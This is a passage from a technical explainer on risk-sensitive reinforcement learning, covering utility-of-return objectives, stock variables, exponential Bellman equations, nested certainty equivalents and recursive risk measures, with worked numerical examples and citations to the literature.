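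The incremental reward also avoids other faults of the per-step square root. A sure reward of 4 has a value of 2 whether it arrives at once or in four equal parts, because the incremental rewards for the four parts are 1, 0.414, 0.318 and 0.268, which add up to 2. The per-step square root gives the four parts a total of 4. If a task gives a reward of 1 for every success, each success adds less value than the one before, so the agent is no longer risk-neutral about the number of successes.

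With accumulated reward in the state, this is an ordinary Markov decision process. Let W_n(x, y) be the best expected sum of new rewards over the remaining n steps. Then

W_n(x, y) = maxₐ E[U(y + r) − U(y) + W_{n−1}(X′, y + r)]

which is the usual Bellman equation without discounting. W_n is just Bäuerle and Rieder's value minus U(y), the utility of what the agent already has, so the best actions are the same. Q-learning and similar algorithms can use the new reward without modification.

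But a designer has to turn off the learning algorithm's own discounting. Suppose the original rewards are 9 and 7, and the algorithm discounts by 0.9 per step. The new rewards are 3 and 1, with a discounted sum of 3.9. If the 7 comes first, they are 2.646 and 1.354, with a discounted sum of 3.86. The terms no longer cancel, so the agent's objective depends on the order of the rewards, even though the designer wanted only their total to matter.

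### Stock

For discounted returns, Bäuerle and Rieder keep the accumulated reward y and the discount weight z as separate variables. Ávila Pires and colleagues instead combine them into a single number, the stock c. After a reward r, it becomes

c′ = (c + r)/γ

If stock starts at zero, it equals y/z, the discounted return so far divided by the weight of the next reward. This expresses the accumulated reward in units of the next step. For example, with γ = ½ and rewards of 1 and 3, stock goes from 0 to 2 to 10. After both rewards, the discounted return is 2.5 and the next reward's weight is ¼, and 2.5 ÷ ¼ = 10.

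The final return is z times the sum of the stock and all future rewards discounted from the current step. An agent that knows only its stock can therefore choose correctly if multiplying every possible return by z never changes its preference between gambles. The square root meets this condition because √(zG) = √z·√G. This is why the agent should take the gamble on 0 or 7 whenever its stock exceeds 3.125, which is equivalent to y exceeding 3.125z.

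Ávila Pires and colleagues prove when the designer can turn such a problem into ordinary reinforcement learning on the state and stock. Writing f for the utility function, they require some number α such that, for every c,

f(γc) = αf(c) + (1 − α)f(0)

Here α must be positive and no greater than 1, and below 1 if γ is. The new task has a discount factor of α instead of γ, and its reward is

αf(c′) − f(c) + (1 − α)f(0)

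Since γc′ = c + r, the first and last terms add up to f(c + r) under the condition. The reward is therefore f(c + r) − f(c), the incremental utility reward with stock in place of y.

For the square root, α is √γ. Suppose γ = ¼, so that α = ½, and the agent receives 9 and then 28. The discounted return is 9 + 28/4 = 16, whose square root is 4. The first new reward is √9 = 3. The stock then rises to 36, so the second new reward is √(36 + 28) − √36 = 2. Discounting the second reward by ½ gives 1, so the new rewards also total 4.

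If the task has a fixed maximum length, the theorem requires only that the new rewards also have a bounded average size. For endless tasks with γ below 1, f must be Lipschitz, meaning its steepness has a fixed limit. The next table shows the α that each utility function would need at two levels of stock when γ = ½. The condition holds only if α is the same at every level.

| Utility | α needed at c = 1 | α needed at c = 4 | Lipschitz for c ≥ 0? |
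|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0.50 | 0.50 | Yes |
| √c | 0.71 | 0.71 | No |
| log(1 + c) | 0.58 | 0.68 | Yes |
| −exp(−c) | 0.62 | 0.88 | Yes |

The square root satisfies the condition on α but is not Lipschitz, because its slope at zero is infinite. The other two curved functions are Lipschitz over this range but fail the condition on α.

No smoothly curved utility can satisfy both conditions for all c. A limit on steepness, at both very small and very large c, forces α to equal γ. The first condition then requires f(γc) to lie on the straight line between f(0) and f(c), which a concave function can do for every c only if it is straight on each side of zero. The only remaining risk-averse functions consist of two straight lines that meet at zero, with the steeper one on the left.

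Such functions are still useful. With f(c) = min(c, 0) and a starting stock of −10, an undiscounted agent minimises its expected shortfall below a target of 10. If it receives 4 three times, its new rewards are 4, 4 and 2, and further gains add nothing. Bäuerle and Ott used this kind of function to optimise the average over the worst share of runs.

Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz condition is sufficient, but not that it is necessary. The square root can be checked directly if the original rewards lie between 0 and some maximum r_max. The new reward √(c + r) − √c then lies between 0 and √r_max, and its discount factor, √γ, is below 1, so ordinary theory for bounded discounted rewards applies to endless tasks as well. Convergence is slower, however, because shrinking the planning error by a given factor takes twice as many passes with √γ as with γ.

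### Logarithmic and exponential utilities with discounting

The table uses log(1 + c) because log(c) has no finite value at zero, so log(c) cannot meet the condition on α. This failure is partly a technicality. Since log(zG) = log z + log G, multiplying positive returns by z adds the same constant to the utility of every option, and stock is still enough to choose between them if the agent starts with a positive amount. log(1 + c) does not have this scaling property.

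For exponential utility, per-step reward does fail to express the utility of the total. The prospecting robot with λ = 1 and γ = ½ should search nearby on its first trip and far on every later one. If it searches far on the first trip and finds nothing, it returns to base in the same state and with the same stock of zero as when it started, but its best action is now to search far instead of nearby.

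Keeping y and z separate solves the problem for both functions. The reward for a step becomes

U(y + zr) − U(y)

with no further discounting, because z already discounts r. These rewards add up to U(G) − U(0) in the same way as before, whatever the shape of U. (For log(c), the sum has to start from a positive amount.) For the robot's first trip, the expected new reward is 0.49 if it searches far and 0.67 if it searches nearby. For its second trip, z has fallen to ¼ and the values are 0.32 and 0.27, both multiplied by the same factor e^(−y). The robot therefore switches from nearby to far, as it should.

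Ávila Pires and colleagues suggest that this different choice of variables may be why Bäuerle and Rieder don't need the condition on α. The formula supports this, since the agent applies U to the discounted total directly, without rescaling it. In endless tasks, the new rewards have no discount factor, so a planner has to use Bäuerle and Rieder's upper and lower limits to guarantee convergence.

Adding these variables doesn't make every objective expressible. Suppose a policy scores 1 if its return is certain to be at least 0, and 0 otherwise. A sure return of −1 scores 0, a sure return of 1 scores 1, and a coin flip between them scores 0. Any expected utility that ranked the two sure returns this way would rank the coin flip strictly between them. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that no reward based on the state and stock can reproduce such an objective. They can still optimise this one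 in undiscounted tasks of limited length by storing the whole distribution of returns instead of an average.

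## For which utilities can accumulated reward be left out?

An agent with square-root utility must remember its accumulated reward, y, because a past reward of 9 reverses its choice between a sure 3 and an even chance of 0 or 7. An agent with exponential utility can forget it. If G′ is the reward still to come, then without discounting

−exp(−λ(y + G′)) = exp(−λy) · (−exp(−λG′))

The factor exp(−λy) is positive and the agent can no longer change it. It multiplies the expected utility of every option by the same amount, so their order stays the same. The table gives the certainty equivalent of the total:

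| λ | Collected so far | With the sure 3 | With the gamble on 0 or 7 | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 3 | 2.90 | Sure 3 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 12 | 11.90 | Sure 3 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 3 | 3.20 | Gamble |
| 0.05 | 9 | 12 | 12.20 | Gamble |

The two options are equally good when λ is about 0.083, whatever the agent has already collected.

### The multiplicative Bellman equation

Let h_n(x) be the lowest value of E[exp(−λG′)] that the agent can achieve from state x with n steps left. Lower is better here, because exponential utility puts a minus sign in front. With no steps left, h₀ = 1, and before that

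h_n(x) = minₐ E[exp(−λr) · h_{n−1}(X′)]

This equation multiplies the exponentials of the reward and the next state's value, whereas the ordinary Bellman equation adds the reward to that value. Bäuerle and Rieder derive it from their recursion with accumulated reward by writing V_n(x, y) as −exp(−λy)·h_n(x) and cancelling exp(−λy) from both sides. For a task with 100 states and 1,000 possible reward totals, a planner then needs 100 numbers per step instead of 100,000.

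The equation goes back to Howard and Matheson's *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972), which Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz describe as the first paper in the field. Many authors still use "risk-sensitive" to mean exponential utility in particular.

Suppose the prospecting robot makes two undiscounted trips with λ = 0.3. For one trip, the expected exponential is 0.651 if it searches far and 0.689 if it searches nearby, so h₁ is the smaller value, 0.651. Adding a second trip multiplies both values by h₁, which doesn't change their order, so the robot searches far both times and h₂ = 0.651² = 0.423. With λ = 1, it searches nearby both times. The square-root robot searched far first and then chose its second trip based on the result of the first.

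Taking logarithms turns h back into units of reward. If C_n(x) = −ln(h_n(x))/λ, then C_n(x) is the certainty equivalent of the best policy, and

C_n(x) = maxₐ { −(1/λ) · ln E[exp(−λ(r + C_{n−1}(X′)))] }

The agent can therefore replace everything after the next step with its certainty equivalent and still get the right answer for the whole total.

### Why no other curved utility works

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, ask which objectives a planner can optimise by working backwards from the last step, without adding anything to the state. They consider known environments with finitely many states and actions, a fixed number of steps and no discounting. In each state, the planner keeps the full probability distribution of future reward, not just its average, and picks the action whose distribution scores best under the objective.

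An objective passes their test if this procedure finds the best policy in every such task. They prove that the only continuous objectives that pass are the expected return, exponential utilities (risk-averse or risk-seeking), and objectives that rank policies the same way as one of these. An objective is continuous if a small change in the distribution of returns changes its score only slightly.

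The proof relies on two properties that any passing objective must have. One is independence, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom about mixing two gambles with a third. Together with continuity, it limits the candidates to expected utilities. The other is translation, which requires that adding the same sure reward to two gambles not reverse the preference between them. If an objective lacks this property, Marthe and colleagues can build a task in which the agent receives a fixed reward and then chooses between the two gambles. The planner makes that choice before accounting for the first reward, so it chooses wrongly.

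A short calculation shows why translation leaves only two kinds of utility function f. Let φ(h) be the certainty equivalent of an even chance of 0 or h for an agent that has collected nothing. Translation requires the agent to value the gamble equally after collecting any amount x:

½f(x) + ½f(x + h) = f(x + φ(h))

Differentiating once with respect to h and setting h = 0 gives φ′(0) = ½. Differentiating again gives

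¼f″(x) = φ″(0) · f′(x)

Since φ″(0) doesn't depend on x, the Arrow–Pratt coefficient of absolute risk aversion, −f″(x)/f′(x), must be the same at every x. So f is linear if this coefficient is zero and exponential otherwise. Square-root utility fails because an even chance of 0 or 7 is worth 1.75 to an agent with nothing and 3.25 to one that has already collected 9.

Storing the whole distribution does not solve the planner's problem, because that distribution covers only future rewards. Marthe and colleagues note that Bäuerle and Rieder's method does not contradict their theorem, since it changes the state, but that the resulting algorithms need much more computation in practice. The theorem is about guarantees that hold for every task, so a planner can still succeed with another utility in a particular task.

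Evaluating a fixed policy is easier than finding the best one. When an action gives a known reward r,

E[(r + G′)²] = r² + 2r·E[G′] + E[G′²]

so a planner can carry the mean and the mean square backwards together and obtain the variance of any given policy's return without tracking y. It cannot reliably find the best policy for a quadratic utility this way, because the better action in the last step may depend on y.

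### Fading risk aversion under discounting

With discounting, a reward total G′ measured from step t onwards adds only γᵗG′ to the return. The exponential still splits:

−exp(−λ(y + γᵗG′)) = exp(−λy) · (−exp(−λγᵗG′))

Accumulated reward drops out as before, but the agent now evaluates its future as if its coefficient were λγᵗ instead of λ. Suppose λ = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and at every step the agent chooses between a sure 3 and an even chance of 0 or 7. Its effective coefficient is 0.1, then 0.09, then 0.081. It takes the sure 3 on the first two steps and gambles from the third onwards, when the coefficient falls below the threshold of 0.083. With γ = 0.99, it takes the sure 3 for 19 steps before it starts gambling.

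A planner therefore has to keep the discount weight z, which equals γᵗ:

h_n(x, z) = minₐ E[exp(−λzr) · h_{n−1}(X′, γz)]

The best policy can depend on time even in a task that never ends. *Policy Stability and Ultimate Stationarity in Discounted Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Control* (Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner, 2026) shows that with finitely many states and actions, there is a best policy that stops depending on time after a finite number of steps.

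They first prove that for every γ below 1, a single stationary policy is optimal for all λ from zero up to some positive limit. Such a task has only finitely many deterministic stationary policies. The difference between the expected exponential utilities of any two is an analytic function of λ, so it cannot keep changing sign as λ approaches zero. Close enough to zero, one stationary policy therefore does at least as well as all the others, and a further argument extends this to policies that change over time. Since λγᵗ shrinks towards zero, it eventually falls below the limit and stays there, and from then on the agent can follow the stationary policy.

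Jaquette stated the result in 1973, but Bäuerle and colleagues found parts of his proof hard to verify and one inequality wrong, so they wrote their own proof. The result fails for infinitely many states, where the switch can come later and later from one state to the next.

Their numerical example is a lottery with a prize of 7, which the agent enters every second step. It has three options:

- Pay 1 for an 80% chance of winning.
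- Pay nothing for a 50% chance.
- Receive 1 and accept a 20% chance.

With λ = 1 and γ = 0.95, the best policy takes the payment of 1 in the first four lotteries and the 80% chance in every later one. Its certainty equivalent is about 22.8. The best stationary policy always takes the 80% chance. Its certainty equivalent is about 21.4, which is about 6% lower because the policy ignores time.

Bäuerle and colleagues show that the final stationary policy always maximises the mean return, so a risk-neutral agent could also choose it. Risk matters only for breaking ties. Among stationary policies with the same mean, the final policy is the one with the lowest mean square, then the highest mean cube, and so on. Exponential utility of a discounted return will therefore not keep an agent cautious indefinitely.

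Whether the fading is a fault depends on why the designer discounts. If γ reflects interest on money, a gamble over $100 in 20 years is smaller than the same gamble today, so less caution is appropriate. If the designer included γ only to keep the sum finite, the agent's decreasing caution over time is a side effect.

### Random endings without discounting

Another common reason to discount is that the task might end. For a risk-neutral agent, discounting by 0.9 leads to the same choices as a 10% chance of ending after each step. Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, show that this equivalence does not hold for a risk-averse agent and that the gap between the two can be arbitrarily large.

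In a task that gives a reward of 1 at every step, the discounted return with γ = 0.9 is exactly 10, and so is its certainty equivalent. Replacing the discount with a 10% chance of ending after each step keeps the mean return at 10, but the agent may collect far less, so with λ = 0.1 the certainty equivalent falls to about 7.2. Discounting leaves the risk of an early end out of the calculation.

Su and colleagues model the ending explicitly and add up rewards without discounting. They assume that the expected number of steps before the end is finite under every stationary policy. Some stationary policy is then optimal under exponential utility, provided the best achievable value is not minus infinity. The effective coefficient stays at λ because no discount weight shrinks it, and the chance of further steps depends only on the agent's current state. The agent doesn't need to track its accumulated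 reward or the time.

The proviso about minus infinity matters when rewards can be negative. If each step gives a reward of −1 and the task has a 10% chance of ending after each step, the mean return is −10. With λ = 0.1, the certainty equivalent is about −30. Above λ ≈ 0.105 it is minus infinity, because as episodes get longer, exp(λ × number of steps) grows faster than their probability shrinks. If every policy has a certainty equivalent of minus infinity, the agent has no basis for choosing between them. A designer can avoid this by lowering λ or limiting the length of the task.

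### A smaller saving for power utility

Power utility, such as the square root, doesn't let the agent drop accumulated reward, but with discounting, stock can replace y and z. Bäuerle and Rieder show this by writing the value function for U(x) = xᵏ as

V_n(x, y, z) = zᵏ · d_n(x, y/z)

With c = y/z for the stock, the function d_n starts from d₀(x, c) = cᵏ and satisfies

d_n(x, c) = γᵏ · maxₐ E[d_{n−1}(X′, (c + r)/γ)]

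Logarithmic utility permits the same reduction when the totals are positive. The table lists what the agent must add to the environment's state, apart from the number of steps left when the task has a fixed length:

| Utility of return | Without discounting | With discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Nothing | Nothing |
| Exponential | Nothing | z |
| Power or logarithmic | y | y/z |
| Any other | In general, y | In general, y and z |

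Bäuerle and Rieder describe the power and exponential problems as similar in complexity. Under discounting, both need one extra variable, which is z for exponential utility and y/z for power utility. After 20 steps, z has a single known value, but y/z depends on which rewards arrived and when. If each reward is 0 or 1, y/z could take about a million values by then. It also has no upper limit in an endless task. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 at every step, it is about 72 after 20 steps and about 1,930 after 50. A planner therefore has to approximate y/z, for example by rounding it to a grid.

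### Exponential utility of each reward

Because exponential utility makes accumulated reward irrelevant, a designer might expect it not to matter whether the function applies to each reward or to the return. In one case this is true. Suppose a gambler plays a series of independent games and can stake any amount on each, borrowing if necessary. The expected exponential of her total is then the product of the expected exponentials of the separate games, so she minimises the product by minimising each factor. An agent with exponential per-step utility minimises the sum of the same terms, again one at a time. Both choose the stake that Bäuerle and Rieder derive for the casino game:

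stake = ln(p/(1 − p)) / (2λ)

when the probability p of winning is above ½, and zero otherwise. With p = 0.6 and λ = 0.01, the stake is about 20.3, regardless of the gambler's capital or how many games remain. Borrowing is necessary for this result. Without it, her capital limits what she can stake now and later, and so it matters again as part of the environment.

Now suppose one coin toss decides ten games, and the gambler must place all ten stakes before she sees the result. Each game on its own is the same as before, so the agent with per-step utility stakes 20.3 on each, or 203 in all. The agent with utility of the return treats the ten games as one large game and stakes 20.3 in total, about 2 per game.

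| Ten games with a stake of 20.3 each | Mean return | Certainty equivalent of the return |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41 | 20 |
| Decided by one coin | 41 | −114 |

Judged by utility of the return, the per-step agent's choice in the second row is as bad as a sure loss of 114, even though the agent could have staked nothing. Exponential utility removes the dependence on past rewards, but the agent must still account for how future rewards are correlated. The multiplicative Bellman equation does this through h_{n−1}(X′), which captures how the next state affects all later rewards.

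### Constant risk aversion and estimation error

Exponential utility lets accumulated reward be left out because the agent judges a gamble the same way however much it has already earned, which the designer may not want. With λ = 0.01 per dollar, an agent values an even chance of a prize or nothing at no more than ln(2)/λ, about $69, however large the prize. It would prefer a sure $70 to an even chance of $1,000 or nothing, even if it had already earned a million dollars. A λ small enough to make it accept such gambles when rich would also make it accept them when a loss could ruin it. In Forethought's takeover example, however, a modest offer is enough because the value of a large prize is limited.

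The right λ also depends on the units of reward. If a developer divides all rewards by 10 to stabilise training and leaves λ unchanged, the agent becomes a tenth as risk-averse about the original rewards. Su and colleagues therefore also study the entropic value at risk, which has a parameter α between 0 and 1 instead of λ:

EVaR = sup over λ > 0 of { certainty equivalent under λ + ln(α)/λ }

Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies this measure by 10 and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. A stationary policy is also optimal for this measure in their total-reward setting. The planner has to solve the exponential problem for many values of λ and compare the results, so a single pass of the Bellman equation is not enough.

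An agent that learns from experience faces a separate difficulty. In the logarithmic form of the equation, the average over next states lies inside the logarithm, so one observed transition does not give an unbiased estimate (Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*). If the agent took the logarithm of each sample, the logarithm and the exponential would cancel, and it would learn the risk-neutral average. It has to average the exponentials first. Marthe and colleagues describe a version of Q-learning by Borkar that does this for undiscounted tasks. In *Risk-averse Total-reward Reinforcement Learning*, Su, Hau and colleagues prove that a different Q-learning method converges in the total-reward setting if its errors stay bounded and its step sizes shrink suitably.

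Averaging exponentials makes bad outcomes count far more than good ones. Suppose λ = 1, the current estimate is 5 and the agent gives each new sample a weight of 10%. A sample of 10 raises the estimate to 5.10, while a sample of 0 lowers it to 2.24. Rare failures are the hardest case. If a policy returns 20 in 99.9% of episodes and 0 in the rest, its certainty equivalent is about 6.9. But an agent has a 90% chance of seeing no failures in 100 episodes, and it would then estimate the certainty equivalent at 20.

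Marthe and colleagues' error bounds show the same sensitivity, since they grow exponentially with the range of possible returns. The effect depends on this range multiplied by λ. For returns between 0 and 20 with λ = 1, the utility curve is about 485 million times steeper at the bottom than at the top, so a small error in the probability of a bad outcome can dominate the estimate. For returns between 0 and 100 with λ = 0.01, the curve is only 2.7 times steeper at the bottom, and the estimate is not much harder to obtain than an ordinary average.

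## What if risk aversion is applied at each step to the value of the future?

With exponential utility and no discounting, an agent can replace everything after the next step with its certainty equivalent and still rank totals correctly. A designer can make the same replacement with any other utility function, but the result is then a new objective, the nested certainty equivalent. Its recursion starts from V₀ = 0 and continues with

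V_n(x) = maxₐ CE[r + γV_{n−1}(X′)], where CE[Z] = U⁻¹(E[U(Z)])

The agent adds the reward to the discounted value of the next state, as in the ordinary Bellman equation, but takes the certainty equivalent of the sum instead of its mean. The equation doesn't include accumulated reward, so a planner needs only one number per state at each pass. In an endless task with discounting, the same value function V can appear on both sides of the equation, and the best action then depends only on the current state, which makes the policy stationary.

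### Two coin flips

Suppose an agent with square-root utility faces two independent coin flips, each giving a reward of 0 or 4, without discounting. The mean return is 4. The return is 0, 4 or 8 with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, so its expected square root is 1.707 and its certainty equivalent is 1.707² = 2.914.

The nested calculation starts with the second flip, which has a certainty equivalent of 1. The agent then treats the first flip as an even chance of 0 + 1 or 4 + 1. The expected square root is ½(√1 + √5) = 1.618, and the nested certainty equivalent is 1.618² = 2.618.

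The gap comes from the runs in which the first flip pays 4. If the agent remembers that win, it values the second flip at 1.83, because it can't end up with less than 4. With nesting, the agent still values that flip at 1, as if it had won nothing.

Under the nested objective, however, future reward does affect the agent's choices. For example, an agent might have to choose between a sure 3 and an even chance of 0 or 7. If it received 9 in the previous step, that 9 has no effect and the agent takes the sure 3. If it will receive a sure 9 in the next step, it compares a sure 12 with an even chance of 9 or 16, which is worth 12.25, so it gambles. Under utility of return, the 9 counts in both cases, so the agent gambles in both.

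Nesting therefore makes an agent more cautious as a task nears its end. For 100 independent steps that each pay 0 or 2 with equal probability, the nested certainty equivalent is about 98.3, close to the 99.75 obtained by applying the square root to the total return. If the agent could take a sure 0.6 instead of the gamble at each step, it would gamble on the first 99 steps and take the 0.6 on the last, however much it had already won. With a square root applied to each reward separately, it would take the 0.6 at every step.

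The nested objective also detects correlation, which per-step utility cannot do. These are its values for the three machines that each make two payments of 0 or 2:

| Second payment | Certainty equivalent of the return | Nested certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Always matches the first | 1 | 1 |
| Independent of the first | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Always differs from the first | 2 | 2 |

In the first and last rows, the first payment reveals the second, so no risk remains for the agent to misjudge later. Sure rewards also keep their full value without discounting, so a sure 3 is worth 3 whether it arrives at once or in three parts.

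### When the two objectives agree

For undiscounted exponential utility, adding a sure amount to every outcome raises the certainty equivalent by exactly that amount. With λ = 0.5, one flip of 0 or 4 has a certainty equivalent of 1.132. Nesting adds this to both outcomes of the first flip, which gives 2.265. The certainty equivalent of the whole return is also 2.265, because past winnings don't affect the certainty equivalent of the second flip.

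The objectives also agree for any increasing U if the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting. Each U then cancels the U⁻¹ from the following step, which leaves U⁻¹(E[U(G)]).

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz state that without discounting the two approaches are equivalent for every measure in the family they study. This is true of exponential utility but not of the average over the worst share of outcomes, which is also in the family. For example, if the measure is the average over the worst half, one flip of 0 or 4 has a value of 0, so nesting gives two flips a value of 0. But the worst half of the actual returns from two flips consists of 0 and 4 in equal shares, with an average of 2. For 100 flips the nested value is still 0, the same as if every flip gave 0, while the worst half of returns averages about 184.

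With discounting, the objectives differ even for exponential utility. With λ = 1 and γ = ½, the prospecting robot maximises the utility of its return by searching nearby on its first trip and far on every later one. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz calculate that under nesting it should search nearby on every trip, with a value of about 1.40. The nested agent applies the full λ at every step, so its caution doesn't fade as the discount weight shrinks. A designer who discounts only to keep the sum finite may prefer nesting for this reason.

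The position of γ matters as well. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz use r + γ·CE[V(X′)], with the discount outside the certainty equivalent, whereas the recursion above has it inside. For the robot with λ = 0.3, each trip adds the following to the value at base:

| Discount factor | Search far | Search nearby | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the certainty equivalent | 1.43 | 1.24 | Always far |
| Outside the certainty equivalent | 1.01 | 1.16 | Always nearby |

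The robot is less cautious with the discount inside, because it then judges a gamble over 4. With the discount outside, it judges the risk of a deposit at its full size of 8 and then halves the result.

### Recursive risk measures

Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures*, work out which measures can replace the certainty equivalent in such a recursion. They minimise costs, so a higher value is worse. For a finite number of steps, they prove that the recursion finds a best policy, and that this policy needs only the current state and the time. Besides continuity and boundedness conditions on the task, the risk measure must meet four requirements:

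- Raising the cost in every outcome never lowers the measured risk.
- Adding a sure cost m raises the risk by exactly m, a property known as translation invariance.
- The risk depends only on the probability distribution of the cost.
- The measure satisfies the Fatou property, a mild form of continuity.

For endless tasks with γ below 1 and bounded costs, the best policy is stationary if the risk measure also assigns zero risk to a cost of zero. The proof resembles the one for ordinary discounted problems. If two estimates of the future differ by at most d in every state, the first two requirements ensure that one pass of the recursion leaves them at most γd apart, so repeated passes converge to a single solution. When costs are unbounded, Bäuerle and Glauner need a coherent measure, which means that risk must also scale in proportion to cost and that the risk of two combined costs must never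 exceed the sum of their separate risks.

The square root's certainty equivalent is not translation invariant. It is 1 for an even chance of 0 or 4, but adding 1 to both outcomes raises it to 2.618 instead of 2. So these theorems don't cover the nested square root, although the recursion still works over a fixed number of steps. For endless tasks, Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz point to work by Marinacci and Montrucchio, who use a different argument to prove existence and uniqueness for a class that includes power utilities.

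Bäuerle and Glauner also connect nesting to errors in the model. Every coherent measure that meets their conditions equals the worst expected cost over some set of probability distributions. For the worst-half average, the set contains every distribution that at most doubles the probability of any event. The recursive problem is then equivalent to a game in which, at each step, the agent chooses an action to maximise its mean return and an imaginary opponent chooses the distribution from the set that minimises it.

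This explains the value of 0 for 100 coin flips, because the opponent can double the chance of tails on every flip, from 50% to 100%. When the worst-half average is applied to the whole return, the opponent can at most double the probability of each complete sequence of flips, so 100 tails in a row remains almost impossible. A designer who distrusts each transition probability separately has a good reason to use the nested version. But if the designer trusts the probabilities and worries about bad luck, the nested value is far too pessimistic here.

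Nesting can also make an agent reckless. Bäuerle and Glauner return to the casino game and find that, if the risk measure scales with the units of cost, the gambler's best nested policy is to stake either everything or nothing in every game, depending on her probability of winning. With the worst-half average, she stakes everything if that probability is above 75% and nothing if it is below. Suppose it is 80%. The worst-half average doubles her chance of losing from 20% to 40%, which leaves a 60% chance of winning. The bet is still favourable, so she stakes everything in all ten games.

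The nested value of this plan is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2 times her starting capital. But she loses everything in 89% of runs, so the worst half of her final outcomes averages 0, whereas staking nothing would have guaranteed 1. She is protected against an error in the odds, but within the worst model she is risk-neutral about her final capital.

### What an agent can learn from samples

Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, ask which nested objectives an agent can learn when it doesn't know the transition probabilities. An optimized certainty equivalent values a random amount X at

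sup over η of { η + E[u(X − η)] }

where u is concave and non-decreasing, with u(0) = 0 and a slope of 1 at zero (or, if it has a kink there, slopes on either side of 1). One can think of η as an amount the agent takes for certain today, leaving the remainder at risk. For exponential utility, suitably scaled, this is the ordinary certainty equivalent. Other choices of u give the average over the worst share of outcomes or, within a limited range, the mean minus half the variance. The square-root certainty equivalent is not of this kind, because it lacks translation invariance.

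Mortensen and Talebi assume finitely many states and actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and a simulator that can sample the next state for any state and action. Their algorithm samples every state–action pair equally often, estimates the transition probabilities and runs the nested recursion on the estimated model. If u is finite everywhere, they can calculate in advance a finite number of samples that keeps the error within any chosen ε > 0, with any chosen probability below 1. Apart from logarithmic factors, this number is proportional to the number of state–action pairs and to 1/ε². They prove that no algorithm can improve on these two rates.

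The number also grows with the square of u(−1/(1 − γ)), the utility of losing the largest possible return. With γ = 0.9, this square is about 295 for exponential utility with λ = 0.1 and about 485 million with λ = 1. With nesting, the agent doesn't have to track accumulated reward, but learning is still slow when risk aversion is strong.

If u equals minus infinity for some losses, no algorithm can give such a guarantee, except in special cases where the objective is just the mean. The clearest example is an agent that cares only about the worst possible outcome. A one-in-a-billion outcome can completely determine the agent's value, and no fixed number of samples can rule out every such outcome. Mortensen and Talebi note that the same impossibility applies when the measure covers the whole return, so nesting does not cause it.

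### The economic origin

Economists developed nested objectives to separate risk aversion from the desire for an even flow of consumption, which time-additive utility ties to one curve. Kreps and Porteus introduced such preferences in 1978 for a finite number of periods, and Epstein and Zin extended them to endless horizons in 1989. In the form that Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz give, with the symbols changed, the value of consuming c now and facing an uncertain future value V′ is

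V = [(1 − γ)·c^(1−k) + γ·CE(V′)^(1−k)]^(1/(1−k))

CE(V′) = (E[V′^(1−α)])^(1/(1−α))

The second line deals with risk, and α is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. The first line combines today's consumption with the future's certainty equivalent, and 1/k is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. (Neither α nor k may equal 1 in these formulas.)

Suppose γ = ½ and α = ½. An even chance that the future is worth 1 or 9 then has a certainty equivalent of 4 for every k. Having 1 today and a future worth 9 for certain is worth 5 when k = 0, 4 when k = ½ and 1.8 when k = 2. Raising k therefore makes the consumer dislike uneven consumption more without changing their attitude to a gamble over the future's value.

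When α = k, the powers cancel and the formula reduces to time-additive utility. When k = 0, it becomes V = (1 − γ)c + γ·CE(V′), a nested certainty equivalent with every reward scaled by 1 − γ. Kihlstrom and Mirman's method also separates the preference for smooth consumption from risk aversion, but it requires the agent to remember the sum of its utilities so far. Epstein–Zin preferences don't require this because they do not depend on past consumption.

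### Transforming the temporal-difference error

Each Q-learning update moves the estimate Q(s, a) by a fraction of the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

In *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Shen, Tobia and colleagues apply a utility function u to the error δ before updating the estimate, which then moves by a fraction of u(δ). Mihatsch and Neuneier had proposed a special case in 2002, in which u multiplies positive errors by 1 − κ and negative errors by 1 + κ. When κ is above 0, negative errors count for more than positive ones, so the agent is risk-averse.

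Let κ = ½ and suppose an action gives a reward of 0 or 4 with equal chance and then ends the task. If the current estimate is 1, a reward of 4 gives an error of 3, which u halves to 1.5. A reward of 0 gives an error of −1, which u scales to −1.5. The two cancel on average, so the estimate settles around 1. A risk-neutral agent would reach the same estimate if it believed the chance of a reward of 4 was 25%.

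In general, the estimates settle where E[u(δ)] = 0, though Shen and colleagues also allow a target other than zero. A single observed transition gives an unbiased sample of u(δ), so the agent avoids the problem of taking the logarithm of an average. Shen and colleagues prove that their method converges. The assumptions of an earlier theorem excluded many useful functions, so *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the guarantee to exponential utility and a function from prospect theory, a model of human choice. *Risk-Averse Learning by Temporal Difference Methods* (Kose and Ruszczynski, 2020) proves convergence with probability one for a version that approximates the values with a simpler family of functions.

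These algorithms converge to a nested value. The error contains the current reward and the estimated value of the future, but nothing about earlier rewards. The condition E[u(δ)] = 0 also defines a different certainty equivalent from U⁻¹(E[U(Z)]), except for exponential utility, where u(δ) = 1 − exp(−λδ) gives the same number. The two flips of 0 or 4 show how far apart the objectives can be even when they agree on one flip:

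| Objective, without discounting | One flip | Two flips |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of the return | 1 | 2.914 |
| Nested square root | 1 | 2.618 |
| Transformed error with κ = ½ | 1 | 2 |

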